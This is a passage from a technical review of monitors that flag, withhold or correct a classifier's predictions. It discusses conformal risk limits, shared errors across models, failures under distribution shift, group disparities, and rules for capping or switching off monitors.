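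The second kind is harder to guarantee, because changing the threshold changes both the number of harmful corrections and the total. Suppose a loose threshold allows 100 corrections, 15 of them harmful, and a stricter one allows ten, three of them harmful. Tightening the threshold reduces the number of harmful corrections but raises their share from 15% to 30%. The conformal rule assumes that tightening the threshold never increases the harm being limited. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof of the guarantee can be extended to rules that are stable, meaning roughly that one additional case has little effect on the result.

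Bai and Jin's solution processes a batch of cases together. For each case, it uses the calibration data to calculate an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when multiplied by the case's harm. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the harm is small. With 100 proposed corrections and a limit of 20%, the system can accept 40 of them if at least 40 have an e-value of 100 / (0.2 × 40) = 12.5 or more. It accepts the largest group whose e-values all meet the threshold for that group's size.

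A system can meet either limit by doing almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that withhold answers. Its method guarantees both a maximum error rate among the answers given and a minimum share of inputs answered. It also gives a lower bound on the system's overall usefulness. If no threshold meets the requirements, the method reports that instead of choosing one.

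### Learn-then-Test: a limit with a safety margin

GUARD's guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. With 500 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the true harm rate at the chosen threshold would typically be between about 3% and 7%, depending on which cases were in the set, and would exceed 5% nearly half the time.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. The developer also chooses how often the harm rate may exceed the limit, such as for 5% of calibration sets. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and tests whether the harm rate there could plausibly exceed the limit. If the test rules this out, the procedure moves to the next threshold, and it stops at the first one where the test can't rule it out. The developer must fix the order of the thresholds without looking at the calibration data.

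The stronger guarantee allows fewer harmful corrections. With 500 cases, a 5% limit and a 5% chance of failure, the statistical test that Pham Cong and colleagues used allows 14 harmful corrections, while the conformal rule allows 24. An exact binomial test, which is also valid when each correction is either harmful or not, allows 16. With fewer than 59 cases, neither test allows any corrections.

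The difference is small when there are plenty of labels. When Pham Cong and colleagues used Learn-then-Test in GUARD, the rate of harmful corrections fell on all seven tasks, and the gain in accuracy dropped by at most 0.4 points. The difference is much larger with few labels, as this table shows for heart diagnosis with only 40 new labels, half of them used for calibration.

| | Conformal rule | Learn-then-Test |
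| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions corrected | 58% | 22% |
| Harm | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Gain in accuracy | 12.8 points | 5.6 points |

With 20 calibration cases and a 20% limit, the conformal rule allows three harmful corrections and Learn-then-Test allows none. In the second column, harm and gain are both lower, and far fewer corrections are made. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) warns about such comparisons, because a model that ignores corrections causes little harm but also loses their benefit. It adds that a model with worse initial predictions can appear to suffer less harm, because it has fewer correct predictions that a correction could make wrong.

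Learn-then-Test doesn't need harm to fall steadily as the threshold rises, so it can also limit the share of corrections that are harmful. The developer runs the test on only the calibration cases that the monitor would correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues did the equivalent for an ImageNet classifier that could withhold answers. They used 5,000 labelled images to keep the error rate among its answers below 15%, with a 10% chance of exceeding that limit.

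More than 20% of GUARD's corrections were harmful on five of the seven tasks at the thresholds it used, so a 20% limit of this kind would be hard for it to meet. A stricter threshold might lower that share, but if the inputs are ambiguous, some of the harm will remain at any threshold.

### Groups and changing conditions

Neither method guarantees that a particular correction is safe, and a limit that holds overall can fail for some kinds of input. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that the majority can be well within the limit while a minority group exceeds it. This happened with GUARD on the emotion task when each input had a 30% chance of being missing. With one threshold and no extra tightening, harm was 16.7% overall but 29.3% for the worst combination of missing inputs. Using a separate threshold for each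 combination reduced the worst-case harm to 18.3%, but each combination then needs its own calibration cases, which may be hard to collect for rare combinations.

The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a developer knows how the mix of inputs will change, the conformal rule can take this into account by giving more weight to kinds of input that will become more common. Suppose 50 of 500 calibration photographs were taken at night, but half of those in use will be. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 5 and each daytime one about 0.56. If a threshold produces harmful corrections on five night photographs and nine daytime ones, the ordinary calculation gives 15 / 501, or 3%. For a new night photograph, the weighted one gives

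(5 × 5 + 9 × 0.56 + 5) / (500 + 5) ≈ 6.9%

The threshold would meet a 5% limit only if the weights were left out. Weighting works only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

Pham Cong and colleagues also tested GUARD in conditions it wasn't prepared for. When they took only the calibration data from another condition, harm stayed below 8% on the three tasks they tried, although the guarantee no longer applied. Reusing the whole corrector was much worse. On gestures, a corrector prepared for a few electrodes harmed 52% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 8.3 points when it was used with many. On sentiment and emotion, reuse lowered accuracy whether the new condition had more inputs or fewer, and harm exceeded 20% when it had fewer.

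A system can usually tell which inputs are missing, so it can switch to a corrector prepared for that condition. It may not notice other changes, such as electrodes that have shifted on the skin, and the limit on harmful corrections could then fail without warning.

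## How do wrong corrections arise, and how can they be contained?

Many monitors compare the base classifier's answer with another model's and flag the prediction if the two disagree. These monitors miss an error whenever both models give the same wrong answer.

### Errors that both models make

The Jaccard overlap measures how far two models' errors coincide. It is the number of inputs that both get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports it for language models that classify documents. On one dataset, pairs of generative models had an average overlap of 0.52, while unrelated errors would have given about 0.13. The overlap between these models and RoBERTa, an older model with a different design, was about 0.24.

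If two models make the same number of errors and their overlap is J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its errors with the other. The table converts the three figures, assuming there are only two classes, so two wrong answers always match.

| Second model | Overlap | Errors that a disagreement check misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar design | 0.52 | 68% |
| Different design | 0.24 | 39% |
| Unrelated errors | 0.13 | 23% |

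With more than two classes, two wrong models can disagree, but they often choose the same wrong class. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A more accurate second model may therefore share more of the first one's remaining errors.

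A monitor that corrects answers by majority vote can still introduce errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Replacing the best model's answers with the majority's would have lowered accuracy by about six points.

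Image classifiers share errors too. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, from random forests to transformers, to identify land cover in an aerial image of farmland. All ten got the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels wrong in each of five training runs. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on such pixels mistook one particular class for another. The recorded light probably doesn't separate those two classes well, so adding an eleventh classifier that uses the same pixels probably wouldn't help much.

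Referring a case to a person may not help either. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) reports 823 skin images that all five of the network designs tested got wrong, when chance would have produced between zero and three. Six experienced dermatologists who were shown 190 of these images were right 29.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% on 80 images that every network got right. Those 80 were probably easier than average, so the gap between difficult and ordinary cases is probably smaller. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because tissue examination had confirmed the diagnosis in 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels the researchers could trace. Some images were blurred, and a new photograph might help with those more than a second opinion.

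Errors that several models share also tend to persist after small changes to the image. In one set of tests in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), a model shown an altered image kept its wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three-quarters of the models from other families had given the same answer, and 27% of the time if at most a quarter had. A monitor that combines a consistency check with a second model may therefore gain less than the separate results for each method suggest.

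### Monitors in new conditions

A monitor's threshold can stop working even when its scores still rank predictions well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found this problem in a classifier. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital. One network detected 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at that hospital, but only one case in 121 at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford patients with edema above others fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but almost none of their scores passed the old threshold. A monitor's suspicion scores could shift in the same way.

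Chapagai and colleagues also built a monitor to find false positives among the networks' findings. It used the margin between a network's score and its threshold, and how consistent the network's answer was when they altered the image. They later added a third signal, which measured how strongly a heatmap of the regions that influenced the network concentrated on the chest.

At the first hospital, one network's more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for the other signals, so the monitor learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, they were associated with fewer errors, and adding the heatmap lowered the monitor's AUROC by 0.023. Refitting the monitor with local labels did not clearly help. The margin alone worked about as well in Hanoi as at the first hospital (0.685 against 0.646). Keeping only the half of the findings with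 the largest margins reduced the share of false positives in Hanoi from 57% to 42%.

Results on artificially altered images also favour monitors that rely mainly on the classifier's output. Shin and Kim set up every detector on ordinary images and recorded its worst result under distribution shift. CANARY's AUROC was at most 0.0002 below that of maximum softmax, while TrustScore's was up to 0.133 below and that of a Mahalanobis distance variant was up to 0.438 below.

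Some other signals help in particular conditions. *RAT*, which measures the size of the smallest change that would flip the label, was set up using only clean images and beat its baselines on all 15 kinds of corruption. Kalita and Singh's consistency score beat the margin on noisy images, although it did worse on clean ones. Its advantage over the margin did not carry over to kinds of corruption absent from the monitor's training data, so a good result on noise is weak evidence of how the score will perform on fog.

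A monitor can do more harm when it changes answers. GUARD, for example, harmed 52% of gesture predictions in a condition it wasn't prepared for. Adversaries can also target the monitor itself, and tests on ordinary errors don't show that it would resist them.

### Average gains that leave a group behind

Withholding doubtful answers can raise overall accuracy while making the remaining answers less accurate for some groups. Suppose a classifier learned from photographs in which most dogs were outdoors and most cats were on sofas. It may treat a sofa as evidence of a cat and confidently mislabel many indoor dogs. A monitor that withholds the least confident answers may then let those errors through while withholding correct but less confident answers about other indoor dogs.

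| | Indoor dogs | Other photographs | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers before | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
| Right answers after | 250 of 650 (38%) | 7,850 of 8,000 (98%) | 8,100 of 8,650 (94%) |

For indoor dogs, the monitor withheld 200 right answers and only 150 wrong ones, because the wrong answers were the more confident.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Their network predicted hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group started below 50% and fell further as the monitor withheld more answers. They prove that, for certain symmetrical distributions of confidence, withholding answers raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

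Withholding answers can also raise a group's accuracy while leaving it further behind other groups. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Another of their tests shows why this matters in medicine. A network that looks for fluid around the lungs can learn to recognise the chest tubes that doctors use to drain it. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated. Letting the network withhold answers had mixed effects on this group.

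Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training networks to do well on their worst group. Withholding answers then helped every group. But this method requires retraining the classifier with group labels, which a developer who can only add a monitor can't do.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, left the classifiers unchanged and tried the largest logit as the confidence score in place of the margin. They tested three models that match images to text descriptions, with thresholds meant to let the models answer about 80% of inputs. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, the margin left one group's coverage 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. Using the largest logit reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

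The same change helped much less on photographs of everyday objects in six settings, and it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the models, the coverage gap didn't shrink, and adding random noise to the margin gave a better combination of gap and error rate. A developer therefore has to compare scores group by group on the actual task.

The choice of groups to check matters too. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines software that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly. The software withheld 19% to 22% of predictions whatever the pupil's gender, but it withheld 15–18% for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones. A check by gender alone would have missed this difference. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that existing methods usually check a few broad groups and can overlook smaller subgroups.

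Label swaps can also favour common cases. In the earlier example of 100 photographs labelled "cat", changing every label to "dog" raised accuracy but mislabelled all 30 cats. A monitor has fewer recorded mistakes to learn from in rare classes, which was part of SelfChecker's difficulty with 100 classes. Overall accuracy can also rise while the most serious errors become slightly more common, as with the extra missed cancers in the skin-lesion test.

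### Several monitors on one classifier

A monitor that works well by itself can do harm when it runs after another one. In the earlier worked example, the monitor flagged 480 errors and 184 right answers, so 72% of its flags were correct. Suppose a second monitor has the same figures, and the two flag 360 of the same errors but none of the same right answers.

If a person has already corrected the errors that the first monitor flagged, the second one flags only the 120 remaining errors, along with its 184 false alarms, so its flag precision falls to 39%. In a two-class problem, swapping the labels that the second monitor flags would repair 480 errors and damage 184 right answers if it worked alone, but when it runs second, the swaps repair only 120 errors and still damage 184 right answers.

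The second monitor could also reverse the first one's correction. Suppose the first changes "cat" to "dog". The second, tuned on inputs that the classifier itself labeled "dog", flags the activations as unusual for a dog and changes the label back. The final label then depends on which monitor runs last.

Both problems come from letting one monitor check another's output. A safer design gives every monitor the classifier's original label, combines their results in one rule and allows at most one change to the label. The developer can then calibrate the combination as a single system. In the example, all 360 flags that the monitors share are real errors, so the rule could change those labels. When the monitors disagree, it could raise an alarm and leave the label unchanged.

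A wrong correction can also cause errors in another program that uses the corrected label. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend monitoring intermediate results wherever one network's output becomes another's input, so that errors don't spread.

### Declines that corrections hide

Corrections can make it harder to notice that the base classifier is getting worse. Suppose the error rate in the worked example rises from 8% to 12%, while the monitor still catches 60% of the errors and a reviewer corrects them. The share of wrong answers that reach users rises only from 3.2% to 4.8%, so a developer who checks only the final answers sees less than half of the decline. The number of flags shows the decline more clearly, rising from 664 to about 896.

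That warning disappears if the monitor adjusts its own threshold to keep the flag rate constant. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule of this kind. The threshold rises after each flag and falls slightly after each prediction without one:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 if flagged, otherwise 0, minus the target rate)

Here η sets the size of the adjustments. If all suspicion scores jump by an amount δ and stay there, the monitor raises about δ/η extra flags in total and then returns to its target rate. With η at 0.05 and a jump of 1, that is 20 extra flags, however long the problem lasts. If the scores instead rise by 1 gradually over 10,000 predictions, the same 20 flags are spread over the whole period, so a flag rate of 5% becomes 5.2%, which is easy to miss.

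Atarmla also proves a limit on any method that reads the same scores. A monitor that has to tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed can miss a fault that moves the scores up to twice as fast. Harmless drift in the opposite direction can cancel half of the fault's effect, and the remaining half looks like harmless drift.

Wrong swaps can also outlast the monitor that made them. If a company stores its system's final answers and trains the next classifier on them, every wrongly changed label becomes a mistake in the training data. A monitor tends to make the same swap on similar inputs, so the new classifier could learn to repeat these mistakes. If the company also took its test labels from the same records, the test would count those mistakes as correct. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using flagged inputs to improve the next version, which is safer if a person labels them first.

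### Independent information

A second source of information protects against a classifier's errors only to the extent that it makes different ones. A different model design gives some protection, since RoBERTa's errors overlapped with those of the generative models less than half as much as the generative models' errors overlapped with each other. But this overlap was still almost twice what unrelated errors would produce, and the farmland classifiers shared errors across ten designs. When the input is ambiguous, a second sensor or a medical test is more likely to help than another model.

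Before relying on a second source, developers can run it on labelled cases and count how many of the classifier's errors it repeats. They should also check that an added signal is worth the labels it needs. In Gogulapati's tests, the monitor that combined three signals could not guarantee an error rate below 5% with 250 calibration images. With 500, it answered substantially fewer inputs than monitors that used only the classifier's output.

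### Keeping the original label

Storing the original label with the corrected one lets developers undo a correction. They can also use the original labels to track the classifier's own accuracy and to keep unverified corrections out of the training data.

There is also a legal argument for showing users the original prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions about credit and reoffending under UK law. One withholds the prediction from the human decision-maker, and the other shows it with a warning. Either could discriminate unlawfully if predictions are more often uncertain for some groups. The paper argues that the warning is easier to justify under the Equality Act 2010, because withholding sends more people from those groups into a separate process that may be slower and less consistent.

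Sargeant and colleagues are unsure whether the warning leads to better decisions, and there is reason to doubt it because people tend to over-trust AI suggestions. Their analysis also doesn't cover replaced labels. The practical case for keeping the original label is therefore stronger than the evidence that users benefit from seeing it.

### Limits on intervention and reversible actions

Capping how often a monitor may intervene limits the damage it can do, even in conditions that nobody tested. If GUARD had been allowed to swap at most 2% of labels, it could have introduced errors into at most 2% of the gesture predictions when it ran in the wrong condition.

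The cap's drawback is that a monitor reaches it soonest when the classifier is making the most errors. When that happens, the system should raise an alarm or refer the case, and tell the developer. An overall cap also doesn't protect rare classes. If a class makes up 2% of inputs, a monitor could change the label of every input in that class without exceeding the cap, so each class needs its own.

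Developers can also start with actions that are easy to undo. A user can correct a wrong label in a photo album, but nobody can undo surgery performed because of a wrong diagnosis. After a silent trial, a new monitor might at first only show alarms, and later replace labels only for kinds of error where reviewed cases show that it would fix clearly more labels than it would break. The results of Jones and colleagues show that withholding answers isn't always a mild first step. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends reporting results by group and documenting what happens to withheld cases. It also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve certain people.

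### Switching the monitor off

A system can stop swapping labels automatically when the flag rate moves outside its usual range. This requires a fixed flagging threshold, since a self-adjusting one keeps the rate near its target. But the rate can also change when nothing is wrong. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a detector that compares current data with an earlier period. On fault-free data, it raised no alarms for 15 batches with the same level of demand as that period, but raised alarms for 29 of 30 batches with a different level.

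The flag rate also varies by chance. In the worked example, 200 predictions a day would produce about 13 flags on average, but anything from 7 to 20 would be normal. If a rule has a 5% chance of a false switch-off each day, the chance of at least one false switch-off in 30 days is about 79%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that one widely used measure of drift gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

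Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the response. The method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities still match actual outcomes. It detected one kind of partial shift 96% of the time, but with an average delay of 1,919 cases. It can also raise an alarm when the probabilities become more accurate.

If some true labels arrive during use, the system can base the decision on the error rate instead. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) starts with a list of possible thresholds and removes each one when the evidence shows that its error rate exceeds a set limit. If none remain, the system needs an update. In tests, the method rejected every threshold as soon as it could after an abrupt shift and kept most of them under steady conditions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for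 Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents another test that limits the chance of a false alarm and signals when a model's performance is bad enough to consider stopping it. A developer could apply either test to the damage from label swaps.

Switching a monitor off also stops it from fixing real errors. A higher flag rate may mean that the classifier is making more errors, which makes the monitor more useful, or that the monitor is raising more false alarms. A reviewer can tell which by labelling 50 recently flagged inputs. In the worked example, about 36 of them should be real errors, and a count near 20 would be strong evidence that the monitor had become less reliable. Until the reviewer finishes, the system can stop replacing labels and show the classifier's own answer with an alarm beside it.
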